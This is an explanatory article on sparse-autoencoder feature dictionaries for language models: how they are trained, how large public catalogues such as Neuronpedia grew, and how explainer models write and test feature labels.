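# Automated feature dictionaries and the large-scale cataloguing of what neural networks represent

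## What a feature dictionary is, and why it is compared with natural history

A feature dictionary is a large set of patterns that researchers extract from the internal activity of a neural network, usually a large language model, so that they can study that activity piece by piece. They extract these patterns with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activity from a few active units out of a large set. Each unit, with the pattern of activity it contributes, is a feature. A dictionary can hold thousands or millions of features, too many to go through by hand, so researchers have other language models write a short label for each one, and the labelled dictionary is called a catalogue.

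Many such catalogues are public. Neuronpedia, a website that the former Apple engineer Johnny Lin created in 2023, had about 50 million searchable entries by autumn 2026, covering models from Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Meta, OpenAI and other developers. Cataloguing features is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to understand trained networks by finding the mechanisms inside them. It is an open question how much catalogues help with this, and several people who build them have pointed to older sciences that began with collecting.

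### Tokens, neurons and activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous one. The list a layer computes for one token is called an activation. In the layers that researchers analyzed first, each number in the list is the output of one neuron, a unit that adds up weighted inputs from the layer before and outputs zero if the sum is negative.

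A neural network learns its weights in training rather than having a programmer choose them. Anyone with a copy of the model can read every weight and activation exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that this is an odd position for a science to be in, because other sciences struggle with imprecise instruments, while neural networks remain hard to understand even with perfect measurements and exactly repeatable experiments.

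The obvious way to start is to collect the inputs on which a single neuron fires, meaning those for which it outputs a large number, and look for what they have in common. Sometimes this works very well. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an image classifier called InceptionV1 and found neurons that fire on curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each responding to a different orientation. As the researchers rotated an image, one of these neurons gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started.

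Other neurons in the same network respond to unrelated things. One fires on cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When the researchers generated images to excite this neuron as much as possible, they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny car bodies, not some subtle feature that cats and cars share. Language models have neurons like this too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

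Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic, and both they and their connections are hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues write that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single connection between them amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

### The superposition hypothesis

The same network contains a clue to how such neurons arise. One of its layers has a neuron for cars, which responds to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. The next layer has no car neuron and instead spreads the car signal over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, since later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear together.

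The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a particular mixture of neurons. With *n* neurons, only *n* directions can be at exact right angles to one another, but exponentially many can be almost at right angles, which is enough to tell concepts apart if few are present at a time.

Suppose an activation consists of just two numbers, each positive or negative, so it can be plotted as a point on a plane. A network can store three concepts in it by giving each one a direction, with the directions 120 degrees apart. When one concept is present at strength 1, measuring the activation along each direction gives 1 for that concept and −0.5 for the other two, and setting negative numbers to zero removes the error. When two concepts are present at strength 1, the measurement gives 0.5 for each, half its true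 strength. When all three are present at that strength, they cancel and the activation is zero. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that each concept is absent most of the time.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove the hypothesis, because they can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which one neuron can only be on or off, and four equally common situations are each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires only in the first situation, the model predicts perfectly there and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average error of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in the first two situations, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the error is ln 2, about 0.69. Training reduces the error, so it favours the neuron that fires in two situations. Partly for this reason, the group gave up trying to train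 language models with easily interpretable neurons.

They turned to analysing an existing model. They trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons in a very small language model, and studied one set of 4,096 features closely. *Towards Monosemanticity* lists features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text, most of which cannot be found by looking at one neuron at a time. The group took no position on whether the model is really composed of these features or whether they are a convenient description made afterwards. The word "feature" is likewise best taken to mean a unit of the autoencoder and its direction, leaving open whether the network has a matching part.

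### What an entry looks like

Feature 1566 in one of Google DeepMind's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, has its own page on Neuronpedia. The dictionary covers layer 20 of the model and has 16,384 features. This one fires on 0.053% of tokens, or roughly one in 1,900. Four language models have each written a label for it:

| Model that wrote the label | Label |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | references to the "Golden Gate" landmark in San Francisco |
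| GPT-4o mini | references to the term "Golden," particularly in contexts related to awards and achievements |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | "Golden" followed by sports teams or awards |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Golden + award/entity name |

The entry also lists the tokens that the feature makes the model more likely to output next. These include "retriever" and "rod", which suggests that the feature covers golden retrievers and goldenrod as much as bridges and trophies. Someone who saw only the first label would have a much narrower idea of the feature than someone who saw the whole page.

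According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a guide to the site, a typical page also shows the passages on which the feature fired most strongly and has a box where visitors can try the feature on their own text. A feature has a strength at every token of a passage, and on nearly all tokens that strength is zero. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) prints some passages for a feature in another model. The feature fires on "want to quickly circle back", on "were forced to retreat" and on a phrase about a return of responsibility. Its label describes prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often with a sense of return or reversal. That seems a fair summary of the examples, but it is rather abstract, and a reader might have come up with a different one.

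The box for entering new text matters because the examples that activate a feature most strongly can mislead, as *Announcing Neuronpedia* acknowledges. Its demonstration uses a feature that seems to be about Star Wars. When a new sentence mentioning Obi-Wan and Palpatine is typed in, the feature activates on those names.

Some labels carry a score, which measures how well a language model can predict where the feature fires from the label alone. Neuronpedia's scale goes up to 100, and Lin reported a favourable example, a score of 96 from GPT-4 for the label of another Star Wars feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) lists the first five entries of a dictionary, whose order is arbitrary, with scores on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A label about words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, and one about legal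 terms and court cases scored 0.19. The label "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than an uninformative label would score. Other entries have no score, including a Neuronpedia page whose three labels give different descriptions of the same feature: academic work, tokens that follow common verbs, and a miscellany that includes making money.

Together, the entries give a view of the model that no single entry can. In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) mapped 16,384 Gemma features and had a language model name the clusters. A large part of the map was programming and code, which they attributed to the mix of text the model was trained on.

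### How the idea developed

The first dictionaries of this kind used pictures. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) introduced the "semantic dictionary", which paired each neuron of an image classifier with an image generated to show what excites it. The article advised against relying on words. The classifier had several neurons for floppy ears, apparently tuned to different degrees of droop and length, and labelling them all "floppy ear" would have hidden those differences. Some things the network detected might also have no name in any language. Today's catalogues of language models mostly do reduce features to words, so the same warning applies to them.

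Two years later, *Zoom In* gave researchers a way to see this work as a science. Olah and colleagues compared the state of the field to the years around Robert Hooke's *Micrographia*, the seventeenth-century book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. They proposed studying networks empirically, much as a biologist studies an organism. They also speculated that different networks learn the same basic units. If the strongest form of this idea were true, they wrote, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features", observed and catalogued across models. They called their evidence anecdotal because it rested on a couple of simple detectors that recurred in different image networks.

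All this took thousands of hours of inspection by people. In 2023 OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* automated the work, using GPT-4 to write and score a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 labels, about a third of one percent, scored 0.8 or better, and most of the neurons they described were not very interesting. The great majority of labels scored poorly, perhaps partly because many of the neurons were polysemantic and had no short description.

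Later in 2023, Cunningham and colleagues applied the same scoring method to features from sparse autoencoders. The features scored higher than neurons, though the advantage shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last. By May 2024, according to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the company had used sparse autoencoders to find millions of features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One of them responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing its strength changed how the model behaved.

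### Natural history and explanation

Natural history means collecting, describing, comparing and classifying things rather than explaining them by laws or mechanisms. Its familiar products include herbaria and beetle cabinets. The builders of feature catalogues have mostly welcomed the comparison. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that researchers approach models "as naturalists studying a complex system". Lin and Joseph Bloom, who ran Neuronpedia when it turned to sparse autoencoders, drew on a more recent kind of collecting. *Announcing Neuronpedia* cites shared genomics databases and the online platforms that helped researchers work together on the human genome.

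Describing, classifying, predicting and explaining are different activities. Suppose a car won't start on some winter mornings. The owner describes the problem by noting that on Tuesday, at minus eight degrees, the engine turned slowly and did not catch. The owner classifies the bad mornings by separating those when the engine turns slowly from those when it spins freely but never fires. With enough notes, the owner can also predict. If the car has failed four times out of five below minus five degrees, it will probably fail on the next morning that cold. But the owner still doesn't know why the car fails. A mechanic can explain the slow mornings. Cold slows the chemical reactions in the battery, which then delivers less current just when thickened oil makes the engine harder to turn. The mechanic can also use this explanation to predict what will happen if the owner takes the battery indoors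 overnight, a case the notes don't cover.

A feature catalogue contains example passages that describe each feature, labels that classify it, and scores that measure how well the labels predict its activity. Explaining what a feature does in the network takes more. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might cause later layers to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The label "full stops" is correct either way. To decide between the two, a researcher has to trace the circuit, the set of connected parts that carry out a computation together. Olah and colleagues did this for the curve neurons. They worked out from the weights how earlier, cruder curve detectors combine to produce these neurons, then set weights by hand according to that account and got neurons that behaved much like the originals.

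A further question is how training produces such mechanisms. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that mechanistic interpretability has generally prioritized describing what networks have learned over explaining how and why they learn it.

The comparison with natural history raises the question of whether this cataloguing is the same kind of work as genomics or the great surveys of the sky, whose records later contributed to theories, or is closer to naming beetles. The question can also be put in terms of explanation, as whether a catalogue prepares for an account of how networks work or takes the place of one. Someone who thinks that enough data makes theory unnecessary could say approvingly that it takes the place of one, while a critic could say the same thing and mean that researchers have mistaken a list of names for understanding.

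## How sparse autoencoders produce the entries

Unlike the stars in a star catalogue, which exist before anyone surveys the sky, the features in a feature dictionary exist only once someone has trained an autoencoder. The decisions that person makes before training affect which features come out.

### Training, step by step

Researchers first collect activations by running a large amount of text through the language model and recording the activation at one chosen place for every token. That place is often the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads and then adds to. A layer makes its additions in two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is made of neurons, then processes each token separately. Researchers can also record the output of either part.

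In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) prepared activations from Google's Gemma 2 models for training. They left out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text and shuffled the activations in batches of about a million. Activations from different places in a model can differ in size by several orders of magnitude, so the researchers also rescaled them to be able to use the same training settings everywhere.

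The second step turns each activation into a list of feature strengths. The list is much longer than the activation. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of dictionaries that Alibaba's Qwen team released for its own models, includes some that describe activations of 2,048 numbers with 32,768 features. If h is the activation and z is the list of strengths, the encoder computes

z = f(W_e h + b_e).

W_e is a grid of weights with one row per feature. Multiplying each number in a row by the corresponding number in h and adding the products gives a score for how well the activation matches that row. Adding b_e raises or lowers each score by a fixed amount, and f then sets most of the scores to zero. The remaining scores are the strengths of the features that fire on this token.

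The third step tries to get the activation back from the strengths. The decoder computes

ĥ = W_d z + b_d,

where W_d has one column per feature. That column is the feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's strength, adds up the results and adds a constant list b_d. Since nearly all the strengths are zero, the sum has few terms: 50 or 100 of them in *Qwen-Scope*.

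The last step compares ĥ with h. Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(z).

The first part is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. S(z) is a penalty that grows as more features fire, and λ sets how heavily it counts. Each training step computes this total for a batch of activations and adjusts the autoencoder's weights slightly to reduce it. Training repeats this over billions of tokens. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion tokens for their smallest dictionaries and 16 billion for their largest. Training uses no labels or list of concepts to find.

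Without a limit on how many features fire, many different dictionaries would reconstruct the network's activations equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains that if features are active all the time, one can rotate their directions and adjust their strengths to get the same reconstruction, so no single direction has to mean anything. Sparsity rules out most of these alternatives, but not all. For example, if two concepts always occur together in the training text, separating them doesn't improve reconstruction. Zhao therefore treats the features as proposals that researchers still have to test.

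### One activation, two descriptions

How an activation breaks down into features depends on the dictionary. Suppose each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The activation (1.2, 1.6) is then the first feature at strength 1.2 plus the second at strength 1.6, and no other combination of these two directions produces it.

Now add a third feature with direction (0.6, 0.8). The same activation is exactly twice this direction, so there are two perfect descriptions of it:

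- the first feature at 1.2 and the second at 1.6
- the third feature at 2

The reconstruction error is zero either way, so only the penalty distinguishes the two descriptions. If the penalty counts active features, it is 2 for the first description and 1 for the second. If it adds up their strengths, it is 2.8 for the first and 2 for the second. In both cases, the description that uses the third feature has the lower penalty. An activation that the smaller dictionary described as a mixture of two features is now described as one, although the language model has not changed.

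Larger dictionaries can contain more specific features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of three sizes on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest has about a million features, including one for popular tourist attractions that fires on the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge. The largest has about 34 million, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge itself.

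A dictionary can have too many directions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, consider an infinitely large dictionary in which only one feature may fire at a time. It could have a direction for every possible activation and so reconstruct each one perfectly, but it would reveal no structure. A low training loss is therefore not enough to show that a dictionary is good.

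### Three ways to decide which features fire

The encoder still has to select one of the two descriptions. If, for simplicity, b_e is zero and the encoder measures the activation (1.2, 1.6) along each of the three directions, it gets 1.2, 1.6 and 2. If all three features were active at these strengths, the decoder would produce (2.4, 3.2), twice the original activation. The rule f has to set the first two features to zero, and the main kinds of sparse autoencoder differ in how they do this.

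**ReLU.** The earliest dictionaries of language models used the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative measurements to zero and leaves the others unchanged. All three measurements here are positive, so ReLU changes none of them. Subtracting 1.2 from the first measurement before applying ReLU would bring it to zero, but would also lower it when the feature is present. For the activation (3, 0), the result would be 1.8 instead of 3. Training can reduce the problem by changing the rows of W_e, which need not match the directions. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that, in general, the measurement for an absent feature is low but not always negative, so ReLU either leaves some absent features active or underestimates those that are present.

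The L1 penalty usually used for ReLU autoencoders makes the underestimate worse because it grows with the sum of the feature strengths. Suppose a concept is present at strength 2 and one feature has exactly the right direction, of length 1. If the feature activates at strength s, the error is (2 − s)² and the penalty is λs. Their total is smallest when s = 2 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.4 the feature activates at 1.8 instead of 2.

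Gao and colleagues used **TopK**, a rule that keeps the k largest measurements and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, the example keeps only the third feature, at its full strength of 2. TopK needs no penalty because the maker sets the number of active features directly. The drawback is that k is the same for every token, however much there is to describe.

**JumpReLU.** Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave each feature its own threshold. A measurement below the threshold becomes zero, and one above it stays the same. With all three thresholds at 1.9, only the third feature fires on (1.2, 1.6), at strength 2. On (3, 0) the measurements are 3, 0 and 1.8, so only the first feature fires, at strength 3. Both reconstructions are exact. The number of active features can vary from token to token.

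The L0 penalty used with JumpReLU is λ times the number of active features. The penalty is the same whether a feature's strength is 1.8 or 2, so it does not push strengths down, but it does discourage weak features from firing. With λ = 0.4, leaving out a concept of strength 0.5 adds 0.25 to the error, which is less than the 0.4 penalty for including it.

Thresholds are hard to train because moving one slightly usually changes nothing for a given activation, so the gradient is usually zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues solved this by estimating the average effect over many activations, using the values that fall in a narrow window around the threshold. In their tests on the model Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK for the same number of active features. Randomly chosen features from the two methods were about equally easy for people and language models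 to interpret, so the gain in reconstruction did not bring clearer entries.

### What the maker decides in advance

Before training a sparse autoencoder, researchers have to choose which part of the network to study. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. They used the residual stream partly because it is smaller than the MLP layer, so training takes less compute. Gao and colleagues used a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, near the end but before the network becomes too specialized in predicting the next token.

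The text corpus also affects which features an autoencoder learns, since a feature for Georgian poetry does not reduce the loss if the corpus contains no Georgian poetry. The *Qwen-Scope* team used in-house data of the kind the models had learned from. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used public web pages filtered for educational content for versions of some of the same models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) made a second set of dictionaries for the chat versions of Google's models by adapting the first set with users' prompts and the models' own replies. Features can still respond to kinds of input that the corpus lacks. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to pictures even though Templeton and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on text.

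*Qwen-Scope* filters extremely large activations out of the autoencoder's training data because they make training unstable. These activations often come from the first token of a text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the Qwen team did not specify the cutoff, so other researchers cannot tell exactly which activations were left out.

Dictionaries also vary in size and sparsity. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B alone, Lieberum et al. trained dictionaries of seven sizes, from 16,384 features to 1,048,576, and released versions of each size with different numbers of active features. He et al. compared two sizes and two levels of sparsity by putting reconstructed activations back into the model and checking how well it still predicted text. Allowing 160 active features instead of 80 generally helped. Increasing the dictionary from about 16,000 features to 65,000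 did not always help, and it gave less stable results on attention outputs. The researchers suspect that the extra features had broken up useful general ones.

People who download a finished dictionary face the same choices. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* download page for one model offers four sizes and three levels of sparsity at selected layers. For most purposes, it recommends the two middle sizes and medium sparsity (about 30 to 60 active features per token). This is practical advice, not a finding that these dictionaries are the most accurate. Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no consensus on how to measure a dictionary's quality reliably, and McDougall and colleagues repeated this in 2025.

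### Dictionaries of computations and of several layers

A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, using a wide layer in which few units fire, whereas an SAE rebuilds the activation it receives. Each transcoder feature therefore describes part of the MLP's computation, pairing a pattern in the input with a direction in the output. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used transcoders to trace circuits. With SAEs before and after an MLP, a researcher can show that a feature for Polish surnames helped to activate a later feature on one text, but not that it generally does so, because the path between them runs through many neurons whose effect varies with the input. With transcoders, a feature's direct contribution to a later one is its strength multiplied by a fixed number calculated from the weights. The group also used the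 weights to work out what one feature responds to without looking at any example texts. The tokens most strongly linked to it included the surname endings "kowski", "chenko" and "owsky". In a blind comparison, the researchers judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 SAE features.

A crosscoder is a single dictionary for several layers or several models. It computes one list of feature strengths from all their activations together, then rebuilds each activation with a separate set of directions. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) give a hypothetical case in which three concepts persist through several layers. Separate SAEs would need 13 features to represent them, while an ideal crosscoder would need three. On a real model with 18 layers, a crosscoder achieved a lower loss than separate SAEs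 with the same total number of features, but at large scales of computation it needed about twice as much computation as they did to reach a given loss. Standard crosscoders may fall short of the ideal, since *fmxcoders* reports that only one or two layers effectively drive each feature on average. A crosscoder trained on two models can separate the features they share from those only one has. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that the unshared features tended to fire often and on unrelated things, which made them hard to interpret. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies crosscoders to snapshots of one model taken during training to follow how features emerge and change.

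### Growth in scale

*Towards Monosemanticity* described a dictionary of 131,072 features. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published one with 34 million. In June, Gao and colleagues reported training a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens. Each dictionary covered a single layer.

These totals include dead features, which never fire. In the largest Claude dictionary, which has 34 million features, about 65% did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million in use. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features could die without preventive measures. To keep features active, they started each one's encoder weights as a copy of its direction and added a term to the loss that trains dead features to reconstruct whatever the active ones miss. Only 7% of the features in their 16-million-feature dictionary were dead, so it had more working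 features than the largest Claude dictionary.

The computing needed to train a sparse autoencoder grows faster than the size of its dictionary. Templeton and colleagues note that it is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues found that larger dictionaries also need more steps. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65. Doubling a dictionary would therefore take about 1.6 times as many tokens and about three times as much computing. Larger language models also need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error.

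*Gemma Scope* extended the method from single layers to whole models in 2024. It contains more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total, or more than 2,000 autoencoders counting every level of sparsity. Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% as much computing as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They saved about 20 pebibytes (22 million gigabytes) of activations, because running the language models again for every new autoencoder would have cost at least ten times as much as storing the results for several weeks.

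Its successor came out in December 2025 and covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the project stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first, and trained more than a trillion parameters. The parameter count includes transcoders and crosscoders as well as ordinary SAEs.

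*Qwen-Scope* followed in 2026 with dictionaries for every layer of seven models. Its listed releases total 544 autoencoders and about 37 million features, counting each level of sparsity separately. Smaller groups of machines can also produce useful collections. He et al. trained theirs on 14 graphics processors, covering every layer of two Qwen3 models and some layers of a third.

Many of these dictionaries are hosted on Neuronpedia, which by autumn 2026 held more than five terabytes of activations, labels and other data for about 40 models, from GPT-2 Small (2019) to recent ones such as Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The site's 50 million searchable entries include directions other than SAE features, and they represent fewer than 50 million distinct concepts. Lieberum and colleagues expected many of the features in *Gemma Scope* alone to overlap, because it covers neighbouring layers of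 the same models and includes dictionaries of several sizes for some layers.

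## How a language model writes the labels

Training a sparse autoencoder gives each feature a direction and an index number but no name. A language model called the explainer writes the label, usually by inferring it from where the feature fires.

OpenAI developed the procedure in 2023 for single neurons. GPT-4 received passages in which a neuron had fired, with its activation at each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. Most of its labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL scored poorly. They were often too broad, and people wrote better ones. Scores improved when the researchers had GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples, checked how the neuron responded to them and asked for a revised label. The pipelines that later labelled whole dictionaries mostly left out this revision step.

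### From passages to a label

Paulo and colleagues adapted the procedure to sparse autoencoders, using Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer. They first ran 10 million tokens from a public text corpus through the model under study and recorded where each feature fired. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% never fired on this text, so the explainer had no examples from which to label them. On a corpus closer to the autoencoders' training text, only 1% never fired.

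For each feature, the explainer received 40 passages of 32 tokens. Double angle brackets marked the tokens where the feature fired, and its activation strengths followed each passage. The prompt also contained worked examples. In one, the marked phrases were "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the sample answer was "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". The explainer had to describe the pattern concisely, without listing alternatives, and give the label as the last line of its reply.

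The feature that fires on "circle back" and "forced to retreat" was labelled this way. All its passages involve going back. Yet the label puts directional movement first and mentions return or reversal only afterwards, so its first half would also fit "she walked into the kitchen". It also doesn't mention nouns, although one passage contains "a return of responsibility". The instructions encourage this kind of wording because they call for a summary and discourage the explainer from giving individual words as examples.

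Paulo and colleagues put the cost of labelling at $200 per million features. That looks low, because the passages alone come to 1.28 billion tokens, which would cost about $440 at the rate implied by the paper's figures for testing labels. Even so, one label costs well under a tenth of a cent. Keeping the cost that low requires short passages, and the researchers expected features that depend on longer stretches of text to get poor labels.

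### Which passages to show

A feature fires strongly on some passages and weakly on others, and its label depends on which ones the explainer gets. The strongest passages for one Gemma 2 9B feature suggest that it is about buffers. Given only those passages, the explainer wrote a label about things that separate or protect, in settings from chemistry to data processing. When it was given passages from the whole range of strengths, its label also covered "buff", "buffs" and *Buffy*, the television series. Paulo and colleagues then had another model use each label to judge whether the feature fires on marked tokens. It was right 95% of the time with the broader label and 80% with the narrower one. Even the broader label doesn't mention that most of the words it lists start with "buff".

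For another feature, the wider sample made the label worse. The labelling model wrote a label about food and meals, often with leftovers, when it was given the strongest passages. When it was given the wider sample, it wrote a label about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which would fit almost any English sentence. The judging model was right 57% of the time with this label, little better than guessing, compared with 89% with the label about food.

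The differences were small across more than 500 features. The median accuracy on this test was 73% for labels based on the strongest passages and 76% for labels based on a random sample. Sampling the whole range is therefore a reasonable default, but it will produce some wrong labels where the strongest passages alone would have led to correct ones.

One way to get better labels is to write several for each feature and keep the one that tests best. The research lab Transluce did this for neurons in a version of Llama 3.1 8B. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared Transluce's labels with labels written in a single attempt. A language model used each label to write some sentences that should activate the neuron and some that should not. The sentences meant to activate the neuron did so more strongly than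 the other sentences for about 90% of Transluce's labels and 86% of the single-attempt labels.

Changing the explainer made little difference once the model was large enough. In the tests by Paulo and colleagues, labels from Llama 3.1 8B reached a median accuracy of 70%, those from the 70B version 76%, and those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75%. Human labels for 100 features also reached 75%. Using more passages also helped little. Accuracy rose from 73% with 10 passages to 76% with 40, and was no higher with 60.

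### Labels based on output

Some features are hard to label even from well-chosen passages. Paulo and colleagues found one in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model output words related to reputation. It fires where such words are likely to come next, which can happen in many kinds of sentence. The words that follow are much easier for the explainer to describe than the sentences before them, because describing those sentences would require working out roughly what the model had computed by layer 32.

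To label features by their output, the researchers cut each passage off at the first token where the feature fired, increased the feature's strength there and listed the tokens whose probability rose most. The explainer then summarized these lists. In a worked example from its prompt, the tokens listed for "Given 4x is less than 10," are "4", "10" and "40", those for "For some reason" are "one" and "1", and the correct label is "numbers". Features with poor input labels had slightly better output labels on average, so labelling may have seemed to fail for some features because it was based on their inputs rather than their outputs.

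Output labels also matter to anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons and found that even the most confident labels had high error rates, and that the neurons had little causal effect on the concepts in their labels. Turning up a feature because of its input label may therefore produce an unexpected result.

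Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two cheap ways to find what a feature promotes. The first, VocabProj, needs only one matrix multiplication. If v is the feature's direction, it computes

w = W_U LayerNorm(v).

LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and W_U is the grid of weights that turns the last activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The largest numbers in w belong to the tokens that the feature's direction promotes most. This method ignores what later layers do with the feature. The second method, TokenChange, accounts for later layers by holding the feature at a high strength while the model processes 32 random prompts and averaging the change in each token's score.

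One of their features fires on text about business and financial competition and promotes the word "war". Together, these two facts suggest trade wars and bidding wars, which neither suggests alone. Across Gemma 2 features, labels based on both input and output evidence did 6% to 10% better than the best single method on both input and output tests. The group also compared input-based and output-based labels by hand for 100 features where both had passed these tests. The labels were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For the other 46, one label completed or generalized the other.

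The output methods also helped find inputs that activate features. The researchers took features that Neuronpedia listed as dead and built prompts from the tokens each one promoted or suppressed. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in MLP layers. In most successful cases, a single token after the start marker was enough.

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each feature an input label, an output label and a sentence connecting them. One feature fires on text about tourism and promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia". Another fires on the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry", and the researchers could not establish any connection between the two. Among 215 features whose input and output labels had both passed their tests, 70.7% had different input and output meanings, though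 these were usually related. Most public entries still give a single description, so a reader often cannot tell whether it describes the feature's input or its output.

### Explainers that run their own tests

An explainer that only receives passages cannot check whether a feature also fires on other text. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to write four possible labels for a feature, make up test sentences for each, and accept, revise or reject the labels according to how strongly the feature fired on them.

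A feature in a transcoder for the model Qwen3 4B shows why testing labels helps. Its original label was about English negative contractions with "n't", but the feature did not respond to "won't" or "don't" in the tests, and the final label mentions only "can't". Another feature's label was about keeping parallel computer processes in step, especially with locks. SAGE confirmed that the feature fires on locks in several programming languages and found that it does not fire on "He turned the lock on the door."

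SAGE can also accept several labels for one feature. One feature fires on "amnesty", "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", but not on "Amsterdam" or "hamster". A one-phrase label would either leave out some of these words or be too general to be useful.

The researchers measured how often a sentence written from the label alone made the feature fire at more than half its highest recorded strength. In layer 23 of the open model GPT-OSS-20B, this rose from 12% with ordinary labels to 67% with SAGE's. When a model used the labels to predict activations on existing text, the improvement was smaller, and in one layer there was none. The larger gain on the first test makes sense, since SAGE develops its labels by writing sentences and checking whether they activate the feature. The experiment covered only ten features per layer.

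Liu and colleagues built a similar agent, DAFI, which also tests output. Its labels scored 91.4% for input, against 78.3% for SAGE's, and 66.7% for output, against 27.8% for TokenChange's. The comparison probably overstates DAFI's advantage, because DAFI revises its labels using the same measures that determine the final scores. It also uses about 760,000 tokens per feature, nearly 600 times the length of the passages that Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer. That is practical for studying a few features closely, but not for cataloguing 50 million.

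### Labels from the direction alone

Two groups have trained explainers that need no example passages. They add a feature's direction to the explainer's own activations while it processes a fixed prompt, and the explainer completes the prompt with a label. (Natural language autoencoders, a related method, put a whole activation into words.)

In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model to reproduce Neuronpedia's labels. The model then proposed several labels for each new feature, and a second model wrote texts based on each label. Further training favoured the labels whose texts activated the feature most strongly. For one feature, Neuronpedia's label was about web development and programming syntax, and a text based on it did not activate the feature. The trained model's label named the Dart programming language, and a text based on that label activated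 the feature more strongly than any previously recorded passage.

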